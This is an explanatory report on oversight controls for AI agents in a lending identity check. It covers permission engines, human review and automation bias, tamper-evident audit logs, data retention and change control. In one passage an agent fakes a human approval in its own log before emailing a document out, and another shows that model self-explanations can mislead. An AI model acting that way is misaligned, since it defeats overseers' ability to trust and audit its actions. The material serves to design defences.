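Tallam built and tested the part that makes the decisions. It calculated the correct permissions for all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains, and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator did not have. Decisions under a 32-clause policy took 5 to 15 microseconds on average. The part also gave the intended responses in replays of some of the paper's example attacks.

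These results show that the decision engine follows its own rules and is fast enough. The agent and the other four planes were simulated, so the results don't show how much useful work a real agent could do under these controls, or how often the controls would block legitimate actions. Tallam has not tested the full system but proposes doing so on a benchmark such as AgentDojo, which has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. Tallam also argues for the system's main safety properties without formally proving them.

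The design also needs access to seven points in an agent's work, from forming a plan to sealing the record. Agent software generally gives access to the tool call but rarely to the plan. A lender building a system now can therefore check calls and record earlier steps in the tool layer, but may not be able to stop a bad plan before the agent starts carrying it out.

### When to involve a person

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human overseers to be able to override the system and to remain alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated results. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the article does not require a person to be present for each decision.

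*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The system automatically blocks dangerous actions and allows low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The identity check could block an approval without a valid document number, allow a policy lookup, and send a rejection based on two different spellings of a name to a person for review.

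Referring every case leaves reviewers less time for each one, so it may not be safer. If the lender has two reviewers who each work seven hours a day, they have about 42 minutes for each of the 20 cases that the system now refers. If the system referred all 100, they would have about eight minutes for each.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had allowed actions without review, sometimes because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Incident reports don't show how often review fails, because they only cover cases where something went wrong.

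Courts in Los Angeles are an example of human review under pressure. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and must check more than a dozen legal requirements in that time. The researchers examined 92 requests that the court had granted and found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment.

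### What reviewers need to see

A reviewer who sees only "approve rejection, case 4711" can do little except trust the system. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that connects the requested action to the earlier steps and shows their combined consequences. For the identity check, the screen could show the two documents with different names, the rule that applies and the letter that will go out.

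Showing reviewers the original evidence can help. Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked them to review debt cases. Some had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the case files. Students with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster than those without it. The gains were largest in tasks that required searching many pages for a fact.

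The reviewers still made mistakes. Among the 11 reviews of cases with defects that should have prevented a judgment, students without the assistant caught the problem in 73 percent and those with it in 82 percent. The sample is small, but the students missed these defects despite having a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, more time than the court's own staff have. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working alone had avoided.

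### Reviewers who accept wrong advice

A randomised trial tested whether training protects reviewers from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that it ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions shown to one group, while the other group's suggestions contained no errors. About 70 percent of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

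AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that the errors affected three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy scores averaged 84.9 percent in the group given error-free suggestions and 73.3 percent in the group given flawed ones. The second group was also 18.3 percentage points less accurate in choosing the leading diagnosis.

In the trial, errors in the AI advice still had an effect even though the physicians had training and could ignore the advice. Both groups had access to AI advice, so the trial doesn't show how well the physicians would have done without it.

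*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment that found a larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, after ten correct ones had built up trust, so the figures may not apply to a product in everyday use.

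People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A lender that warns its reviewers only about automation bias could lead them to overturn good recommendations.

Warnings about specific cases may work better than general training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 physicians trained in AI on six cases, three of which came with wrong advice. Physicians who also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation scored significantly higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The ratings combined the judgements of three language models from different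 families, so if all three made the same error, wrong advice could be rated green.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. If a reviewer can accept the model's rejection of an applicant with one click but must write an explanation to overturn it, the lender is encouraging reviewers to agree. The lender could ask for a short reason in both cases.

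### Authority and planted cases

Reviewers need the power to act on what they see. In an example about assessing applicants, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides this power between layers of oversight. A person handling an individual case can ignore the AI's assessment and make their own, while people who monitor the whole system can stop the assessment software. The lender could likewise let any reviewer hold back a letter, and name someone on each shift who can stop all automatic decisions.

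A reviewer's authority to override the system means little if using it harms their career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against speed targets that penalise people for overriding the system. It also recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong.

The lender can use similar cases to measure how well reviewers perform at work. It adds invented applications that carry wrong recommendations to the normal queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. By the 3/n rule, reviewers must catch about 30 out of 30 to show that they miss fewer than 1 in 10. If they miss one, the lender needs about 46 cases. At two planted cases a week, 30 cases take 15 weeks, and the result describes the team as a whole rather than each reviewer.

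The queue should also include invented cases with correct recommendations, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The software has to prevent invented cases from triggering real letters or credit-bureau lookups. Reviewers should know that the queue contains invented cases, but not which ones they are.

### What the controls cost

The automatic checks add little delay compared with human review. Guda and colleagues give a simple formula for the average time to resolve a case:

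average time = A + (1 − p)W

A is the time the automatic part takes, p is the share of cases that need no review, and W is the wait for a reviewer. If 80 percent of cases need no review and the rest wait a full week, review adds 1.4 days to the average time. Halving the share of cases sent for review would save 0.7 days, while speeding up the automatic part would save very little. The formula treats the wait as fixed, but a sudden rise in cases sent for review would lengthen it.

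Controls can increase capacity. Suppose the credit bureau allows 600 lookups an hour. If each case uses two, the system can handle 300 cases an hour, but an agent that makes six lookups per case reduces this to 100. Guda and colleagues argue that least privilege helps by restricting which tools an agent can use. The lender would also need to limit the number of calls, because an agent can waste lookups with a tool it is allowed to use.

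Redaction removes context that might settle a case. Suppose an applicant's passport and bank account have different surnames because she recently married, and she has included her marriage certificate. If the extraction program has no field for a previous surname, the model receives only the mismatch. A reviewer has to look at the certificate, which is one reason about one case in five goes to a person. Adding the field would reduce referrals but send more information to the model.

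A badly written control can consistently block legitimate actions. One airline check that Reddy and colleagues tested was meant to stop incorrect baggage changes, but 40 of its 42 blocks were wrong. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into automatic checks. One policy required an agent to verify a user's identity before any action. The software turned this into a check that blocked every tool, including the two the agent needed to verify identity, so no conversation could proceed.

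Even a sound control may reduce how many tasks an agent completes. Tallam cites results in which CaMeL, a design that restricts where an agent can send data, completed 77 percent of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84 percent for an agent without defences. Before switching on a new control, a lender can replay old cases that its reviewers consider correct and count how many the control would block.

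Some of the people a control excludes may not appear in those cases. The identity check required two contact channels, which shut out roughly one applicant in nine, typically people who had lost access to an old email address. These applicants never received a case identifier, so the lender has to count them at intake to know whom the requirement shuts out. Guda and colleagues report that the lender considered a separate route for them but abandoned it, partly because it would have cost more than the product could support. They also note that the 2026 amendments to Regulation B removed the test for unintended discriminatory effects, although state laws may still apply.

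## Recording decisions so that they can be reconstructed

The tool layer records every call it checks. A reviewer may need those records years later, after the lender has changed its model, its policy and some of its staff. The lender therefore has to decide what to record, when to record it, how to make later edits to the records detectable, and when to delete them.

### Why ordinary logs fall short

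A typical log entry might be "14:02:11, credit-bureau call succeeded, 340 ms". This helps an engineer find a slow connection, but it doesn't show a reviewer whose file the system fetched, what the bureau sent back or which policy required the check. Tallam wants engineers to design evidence for auditors, regulators and incident responders from the start, and contrasts this with "logging tagged for compliance".

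Guda and colleagues report that no agent framework in their deployment could produce adequate evidence for a refusal letter without extra software. The manual process that the agents replaced was also unreliable. Reviewers worked in several systems and left unstructured notes, so the lender could reconstruct the factors behind a decision only in some cases. The agents divide the work, with one retrieving documents, another drawing conclusions and a third combining the results. A list of model calls doesn't show which document influenced which conclusion, so the engineers had to record the messages between agents as well.

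Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined what developers log in practice. They chose 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security, and classified a sample of 340 logging statements:

| What the statement recorded | Statements | Share |
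|---|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging messages and general information | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 48 | 14.1% |
| Model performance, such as accuracy | 17 | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

None of the categories covered fairness, privacy or explainability, although some developers did calculate such figures. One credit-risk project saved its fairness results in a separate file, which an auditor could still use, so counting logging statements somewhat overstates the gap. The study also examined source code, not records of real decisions, and a bank's private systems may differ from open-source projects.

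Foalem and colleagues recommend logging a list of metrics under five headings. They asked 2,735 contributors to the projects for their opinion of it, but only 22 (0.8 percent) replied, and most of those were researchers. All 22 agreed that performance metrics should be logged, and 21 agreed that fairness metrics should be. But when asked what they consider or log themselves, 20 chose performance metrics such as accuracy, and nobody chose measures of whether similar individuals get similar treatment. So few volunteers can't establish that the list is right, and agreeing that a metric should be logged takes less effort than logging it. Most of the recommended metrics also describe the model as a whole, so a lender that logged all of them might still be unable to explain why it refused a particular applicant.

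### The evidence record, field by field

Suppose case 4711 concerns an applicant whose passport and bank account show different surnames. The system proposes a rejection, and a reviewer confirms it. The evidence record could contain the following fields.

| Field | Entry for case 4711 | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | A random code, attached to every event | Which events belong to this applicant |
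| Sequence number | 1 to 50 | Whether an event is missing from the middle |
| Time and writer | 14:02:11, tool layer | The order of events, and who vouches for each |
| Model | Exact version and settings, including temperature | Whether it was the approved model |
| Prompt | Version 9, with its hash | Which instructions the agent had |
| Policy | Document, version 14, its hash and the time of retrieval | Which rules applied that day |
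| Inputs | The redacted fields that the model received; hashes of the original documents | What the model had to work with |
| Retrieved documents | The policy section on differing names | Which text influenced the proposal |
| Tool calls | Tool, permission, request, response, start and finish | What the system did outside the model |
| Checks | Document number valid; names differ | Which controls ran, and their results |
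| Human actions | Reviewer, the screen they saw, their decision and reason | Who could intervene, and whether they did |
| Outcome | Rejected; letter sent on 14 March | What happened to the applicant |
| Factors | Names differ; no proof of a name change on file | What the letter may give as reasons |

The case identifier should not contain a name or date of birth, because it will appear in many systems, some of them outside the lender's control.

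*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording settings that materially affect behaviour, including prompts, decoding settings, retrieval and tools, but not every minor option. It also recommends recording who could change the system or return it to an earlier version. The lender can store each configuration once and put its hash in each record instead of copying everything. If auditors later find that agents applied a superseded policy, the lender can search for that policy's hash and find every applicant it affected.

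Hashes save space, but a hash can only confirm a document that somebody still has. If the lender keeps only the hash of the credit bureau's response, a reviewer can't find out what the response said. The lender should keep whatever it needs to rerun the decision, and use hashes for items that it stores elsewhere.

A shared identifier groups the events of a case but doesn't show how they depend on each other. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that records these dependencies. Its six event types are a source document, a retrieval, a data transformation, a model output, a decision, and a person's sign-off. Each event links to the earlier events it relied on. A reviewer could follow the links from the rejection in case 4711 back to the model's output, then to the policy section and the extracted names, and finally to the hashes of the passport and bank statement.

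The record should also show who wrote each entry. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that agents often record their own approvals. In case 4711, the entry "reviewer approved" should come from the review screen where the reviewer logged in, not from the agent seeking approval.

Staff will sometimes need to correct an entry. In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), they add a new event that refers to the original and leave the original unchanged. If a lender corrects a March entry in June, for example, a reviewer can still see what the lender believed in March as well as the correction.

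### Factors and explanations

The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in correctly. If ordinary code rejects an application because two surnames differ and there is no proof of a name change, the program can record both facts as it applies the rule. Those facts are the factors in the decision, provided the system read the names correctly. If a language model weighs the evidence and proposes the rejection, its account of what mattered is only more generated text, even if the model fills in a fixed field instead of writing a paragraph.

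*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reasons to doubt a model's explanations of its own decisions. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. The explanation can vary between runs, and asking for one may change the decision. A lender that wants explanations should therefore test the system with the request for an explanation in the prompt.

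A model's explanation of its decision can be frank but inaccurate. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six frontier models judge authors' ages, revealed the correct answers and asked the models to explain their judgments. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. But in separate sessions without identifying information, it had the lowest accuracy and highest stated confidence of the six.

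*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations help an observer predict their behaviour on average. However, about 7 percent of the explanations from frontier models, and 15 percent from two small ones, misled every model that used them to make a prediction. An engineer looking for faults can tolerate some misleading explanations, but a lender that has to state the actual reasons in each letter can't, because it doesn't know which explanations are misleading.

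The lender already tests its refusal letters by rerunning cases with one fact changed, and such reruns can also expose false explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it mentions the changed fact when that fact altered the decision and omits it when it did not. If a different postcode turns a rejection into an approval but the explanation still cites surnames rather than the postcode, the explanation is false.

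A lender can avoid much of the problem by dividing the work. The language model reads documents and proposes findings, such as "the surnames differ", and a coded rule turns the findings into a decision. Cases that no rule can settle go to a person, who selects the factors behind the decision while making it, because people also invent tidy reasons afterwards.

The model's own account can still be worth keeping. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to record reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. The lender could store these traces in a separate field, labelled as text written by the model, and prevent the letter program from reading that field.

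### Saving the record before acting

When a program writes to a file, the operating system often reports success while the data is still in memory. If the power fails a moment later, the data is gone. To prevent this, the program has to *synchronise* the file, which means asking the system to put the data on the disk and waiting until it has done so. For a consequential action, the safe order is:

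1. Prepare the record of the decision.
2. Write it and synchronise it.
3. Confirm the decision, and only then let the action go ahead.
4. Record the result of the action.

The proof behind Guda and colleagues' final check assumes that every event is in durable storage before the action it describes takes place.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) explains why no design removes the need to save a decision's record before confirming the decision. If the system confirms first, a crash can always come between the two steps. Neither a background queue nor a cryptographic proof removes that interval.

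Beshane's prototype issues a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt identifies the request and the record, and states whether the record had reached durable storage. An applicant's representative or an auditor with the receipt can later demand the matching record. In a test with four parallel workers, synchronising every record cut throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to about 242 and raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds.

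The paper replaces an earlier one by Beshane and withdraws many of its claims. The earlier paper described a system that produced proofs in the background using *zero-knowledge* cryptography, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. It also reported performance that the released prototype did not reproduce. Beshane now calls the proof component a "dummy" and has removed it. The new paper states that the prototype doesn't prove that a model or policy ran correctly, doesn't stop a dishonest holder of the signing key from creating two versions of history, and doesn't establish compliance with any law. Buyers who relied on the earlier paper would have expected an audit trail with almost no overhead that did not exist, which is a good reason to ask a vendor for a test in which somebody crashes the system.

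Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a program that approves or refuses agents' tool calls. The program saves each decision in a database before returning it, and returns no decision if the save fails. In 70 runs with about 156,000 requests, Shaw killed, froze or slowed its components, cut the network and filled the storage. Every decision that reached a client was in the records.

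Shaw then changed one database setting, so that the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk. In five runs with a database crash, seven confirmed decisions disappeared, at least one in every run. The remaining records still passed every integrity check, because the lost records were the newest and no remaining record referred to them. Shaw found the losses only by comparing the database with a list the clients had kept.

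The experiment ran on one laptop and did not include a power cut, and Shaw wrote both the program and the checker. The zero result therefore may not hold on another system. The losses are the stronger finding, because they show that one ordinary setting can make the whole arrangement fail without any visible sign.

Saving first leads to a different kind of error. In Shaw's runs, 287 requests got no answer although their decisions were on record, and 4,548 answers arrived after the client would have stopped waiting. A saved approval doesn't show that the approved action took place. For case 4711, the lender needs a separate entry from the letter service showing that it sent the letter.

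A client that gets no answer may also retry and create a second record. Each attempt should carry the same request number so that the system can recognise a repeat and return the original decision. Shaw's program does this in the usual case, but its code would still allow a duplicate if a record was saved and the confirmation was lost.

Some designers let the agent keep acting when its recorder fails. Shaw cites a widely used policy engine that holds its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest when space runs out, and a gateway whose audit queue lost data in production without anyone noticing. A lender with 100 cases a day can wait for its database. A system that has to act anyway, such as one that shows sepsis alerts, can write what Shaw calls a *gap marker*, a short note on the local disk that an action went ahead without a recorded decision. Shaw's program does this by default, so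 a lender would have to set it to refuse any action it can't record.

### Detecting later changes

A saved record can still be altered. An employee who learns that a case is going to court might add an entry for a check that nobody did. Engineers can make such changes detectable by combining several techniques, each of which covers a weakness in the one before it.

SHA-256, a common method, computes a hash from each record, and the hash no longer matches if anyone edits the record. But an employee who can edit the record can usually also replace the hash with a new one that matches.

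**Hash chains.** In a chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash of the record before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ followed by record i)

If the employee edits record 10, its hash no longer matches. If they replace that hash, record 11 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the chain. Nakrani tested this in AuditWeave by editing, deleting, inserting and reordering events, 500 times each, and the software detected all 2,000 changes. Recording an event took 22 microseconds, which is 93 times as long as adding it to a plain list but negligible compared with the time a call to a language model takes. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds.

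The perfect score confirms that the software implements the mathematics correctly. It doesn't cover an employee who controls the storage, edits a record and recalculates every later hash, an attack Nakrani acknowledges would succeed. Deleting the newest records also leaves a valid chain, as in Shaw's experiment.

**Merkle trees.** To check one record in a chain, a reviewer has to go through the rest of the chain. A *Merkle tree* makes this much quicker. With eight records, the software:

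1. calculates a hash for each record;
2. joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four;
3. repeats this to get two, and then a single hash called the *root*.

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the lender supplies the hash of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. The reviewer combines these with record 3 and should get the root. A proof needs three hashes for a log of eight records, and one more each time the log doubles. For 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, it needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof.

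The lender can therefore prove that case 4711 is in the log without showing the reviewer anyone else's file. The proof can't show that this is the only record ever made about the applicant, and it is only as reliable as the root that the reviewer compares it with.

The lender can sign the root with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The reviewer must get the public key from somewhere other than the log, because a forger could store a false key next to a false signature. Whoever has the secret key can still sign two different histories and show each to a different auditor.

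**Outside witnesses.** To prevent this, the lender regularly sends the root to a party it doesn't control, such as a timestamping service or its auditor. If the lender later rewrites the log, the new root won't match the witness's copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log kept by the operator alone still requires people to trust the operator. It uses a blockchain as the witness but acknowledges that a timestamping service could work instead. *Mandato* (2026) plans to use timestamps from qualified EU providers, which carry a legal presumption of integrity.

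Records written since the last message to the witness have no such protection. A lender that writes 5,000 events a day and sends the root once a day could lose or rewrite up to a day's records without leaving a mismatch. Sending the root every hour reduces that to about 200 events on average. The message is only 32 bytes, so there is little reason to send it less often.

### A false record, perfectly preserved

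Hashes, signatures and witnesses can't correct a record that was wrong from the start. If the extraction program misread a date of birth, every check will still pass. Nakrani states that AuditWeave assumes honest recording at the start.

These techniques also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal, because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it. *Mandato* makes a stronger claim, that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator. This can hold only for records that entered the log before a checkpoint, so it doesn't cover calls that bypassed the tool layer.

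Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email, and its agent emails a document to a journalist. The agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's name, so the email appears to have been approved. But the confirmation came from the agent's own chat window, and the server that issues permissions has no record of one for this email. The mail gateway's record shows that the email was sent. Nobody tampered with these records, but an auditor can find the violation only by comparing all three. If the permission server's records for that hour had been missing, the auditor could not have determined whether the email was approved.

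For the identity check, separate records would come from sources such as the tool layer, the review screen, the letter service and the credit bureau. Comparing these records would help the lender more than adding a stronger signature to one of them.

### How much there is to store

The storage needed for 100 cases a day depends mainly on whether the lender keeps the original documents. The sizes in this table are assumptions, which a lender should replace with its own measurements.

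| What the lender keeps | Size per case | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 events of 2 KB | 100 KB | 3.7 GB | 18 GB |
| Text to and from the model, 10 calls of 20 KB | 200 KB | 7.3 GB | 37 GB |
| 3 original documents of 2 MB | 6 MB | 219 GB | 1.1 TB |

Five years of all these records would fit on one ordinary hard drive, though the lender should keep more than one copy. Storing two hashes per event adds about 3 percent to the figure in the first row.

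Recording is also fast enough. If the system synchronises each of a case's 50 events separately, at 16 milliseconds each, recording adds 0.8 seconds to the case. The lender writes one event every 17 seconds on average, while Shaw's laptop wrote 56 a second to a single chain. Checking a year's chain at AuditWeave's speed would take about 22 seconds.

The scans of passports and bank statements make up 95 percent of the total. The reason to delete them is privacy rather than cost, because they would harm applicants the most if they leaked.

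### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

A lender needs records for as long as someone might challenge a decision, and the law sets minimum periods for some logs. But under data protection law, a lender may not keep personal data longer than it needs. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that many organisations keep every log in case it proves useful as evidence. In 2022 Belgian regulators reprimanded one for logging too much information about people's requests to have their data erased. The paper advises organisations to log only what is essential, keep erased data out of their logs, and set an expiry date for old logs.

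The system should collect only the data a reviewer needs to explain a decision. To explain the rejection in case 4711, a reviewer needs to know the two surnames, the rule and which proof was missing, but not the applicant's bank transactions, which were on the same statement. The system can leave the transactions out when it extracts the fields.

*Mandato* replaces values with their hashes to collect less, but Beshane warns that a hash doesn't hide a value that has few possibilities. There are only about 29,000 birth dates in an 80-year range, and a computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second to find the match. The lender should add a long random number to the value before hashing it, and store that number with the personal data so that deleting the data also deletes the number.

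**Identities should be stored separately.** In the system that Guda and colleagues describe, the list that connects the redaction proxy's tokens to people never leaves the lender's controlled environment. The lender can use the same tokens in its evidence records, so an engineer investigating an error sees "applicant T-88213" instead of a name. This lowers the privacy risk, but an unusual combination of employer, income and postcode may still identify someone.

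Removing a record to erase its contents would break the hash chain that makes tampering evident. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by encrypting the sensitive contents and leaving the encrypted text out of the hash calculation. The chain covers only the decision and hashes of the contents. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted text, marks the entry as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. A reviewer can still verify that the lender made a decision and what it was.

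If the lender encrypts each applicant's data with a separate key, it can also erase one person's data everywhere, including in backups that are hard to edit, by destroying that key. This works only if no copy of the key survives in a backup. A data protection authority may not accept the destruction of a key as erasure, so the lender should ask its lawyers before relying on this method.

Once a lender erases the passport scan, nobody can check whether the system misread the date of birth. The lender can limit this loss by setting different retention periods for different items. It might delete the scans soon after the time for complaints has passed, keep the extracted fields and factors until legal claims expire, and keep model versions, policies and anonymous totals for longer, in case a pattern of discrimination emerges late.

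**If an applicant sues, the lender must keep the evidence past its scheduled deletion date.** *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, has a *hold* that blocks ordinary deletion, the erasure of personal data and the regular clean-up. The software checks for holds again before each clean-up action. Someone should review each hold periodically, because the data will be kept forever if nobody lifts the hold.

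Reviewers should be able to open the cases assigned to them, and engineers should work with tokens in place of names unless they can give a reason for needing a name. The people who run the agents should not be able to change or delete the evidence. Looking up the identity behind a token could require a second person's approval, and the system should record every lookup and its purpose so that a lender, for example, can tell who has looked up its applicants.

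## Managing changes, monitoring and incidents after release

The lender approved one specific combination of model, prompts, policy and tools, based on evidence from past applicants. That evidence stays valid only while the system and its applicants resemble those tested.

### Why evidence expires

Several things can change after release, and the lender controls only some of them:

- The vendor replaces the model or alters how its servers run it.
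- A government issues a new passport design, or the credit bureau changes the format of its files.
- Compliance staff rewrite the verification policy.
- The lender advertises to a new group, so the applicants differ from those in the tests.
- Reviewers get used to the system and check its proposals less carefully.

These changes may cause no visible fault. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model can get worse when its data changes, even while processor and memory use look normal, so an engineer who watches only the servers won't notice.

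Regulators that approve products before sale face the same difficulty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. But manufacturers of AI devices expect to keep changing them.

### Deciding what a change requires

Repeating every test after every change would be slow, and repeating none would leave the lender relying on evidence about a system it no longer runs. The assurance case helps here because it connects each claim to its evidence. For each proposed change, the lender can follow these steps:

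1. Ask whether the change alters the system's purpose, the people it serves, what its agents are allowed to do, or a limit in one of the claims. If so, the change needs a new approval.
2. Otherwise, list the claims whose evidence depends on the changed part. If there are none, record why and release the change without new tests.
3. If there are some, retest those claims against their original limits. Release the change only if they all pass.

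| Change to the identity check | What it could affect | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling on the intake page | No claim | No new evidence |
| Reworded prompt for the orchestrating agent | Wrongful rejections, consistency | Partial retest |
| New model version from the vendor | Wrongful rejections, consistency | Partial retest |
| Policy drops a verification step | Applicants to whom the step applied | Partial retest |
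| System starts to accept residence permits | The people it serves | New approval |
| Agent gains permission to send letters | What the agent may do | New approval |

A new model doesn't affect the claim about valid document numbers, which ordinary code enforces. Claims that depend on the model's behaviour need new evidence each time the model changes, so enforcing rules in code also reduces the work needed for later changes.

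A retest can reuse old cases. Suppose the lender runs the current and new versions on the same 1,000 old applications and they disagree on 40. Reviewers can compare the versions by examining only those 40. If the current version was right in 28 and the new one in 12, the new version makes 16 more mistakes per 1,000 applications. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur in fewer than 2 out of 100 comparisons. Before release, two runs of the same version disagreed on 11 applications in 1,000, so a dozen disagreements between versions would not by themselves suggest that anything had changed. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

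The developer who made a change should not decide alone that it needs no tests. The lender can check these decisions by running the full set of tests on a few changes that staff classed as harmless.

Small losses can also add up. If each update may be up to half a point less accurate than the version before it, six updates could lower accuracy by three points even though each stayed within the limit. The lender should therefore compare each new version with the originally approved one as well as with the current one.

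### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A medical-device manufacturer can agree some future changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write such a plan for a device that uses AI. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. The guidance is not binding, but under US law a change that follows an authorised plan needs no new application.

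**Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes and the performance it expects from each. It also states how often it will make them, whether software will apply them automatically, and whether all devices will get the same updates or some hospitals will get their own.

In the **modification protocol**, the manufacturer sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update for each change. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. The tests compare the modified device with both the original and the latest version to guard against the gradual losses described above.

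In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The manufacturer also explains how the tests in the protocol would keep the device safe.

In a hypothetical example from the FDA, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original model's. A retrained model that meets both conditions can go into use without a new application. In another version, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

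A planned change can still need a new application if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol. In an example about ventilator settings, this happens because the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard, which is the method for establishing the right answer in each test case.

If a change misses its pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the change. It may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable if a scanner broke during the test, but allowing it also gives manufacturers a reason to find an outside cause when they want to release an update. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

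Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study that found authorised plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. For 72 percent of the plans, public documents covered all three parts and a way of notifying users. The researchers call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are unknown. Some manufacturers may not have intended to change their devices, and the FDA issued its final guidance only near the end of 2024. The figures therefore don't show whether the plans work well for manufacturers that use them.

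A lender doesn't need the FDA's permission for anything, but it can borrow the format. A plan for replacing the model in the identity check might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry for the identity check |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A newer model from the same vendor, at most four times a year, with the same inputs, tools and permissions |
| Modification protocol | New test cases for every accepted document type; the original limits; comparison with the first and the current version |
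| Impact assessment | The new model may misread some documents or names; the old version stays available for a month in case staff need to return to it |

### Planned changes under EU law

Similarly, the EU AI Act requires a new *conformity assessment*, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market, after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. A change that the provider planned in the first assessment does not count as a substantial modification. Article 43 expressly applies this rule to systems that continue to learn after release, if the technical documentation describes the changes.

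The AI Act differs from the US arrangement mainly in who examines the plan. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a credit system carries out its own conformity assessment, so it can plan changes without outside approval. If a provider writes "we will improve the model from time to time" and treats every later change as planned, a market surveillance authority could reject this when it examines the file. A provider that describes each change as precisely as the FDA recommends has a much better defence. The system must still meet the Act's requirements after a planned change.

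It is not yet clear how much detail is enough. Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but the Commission's AI Office was still developing them in June, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

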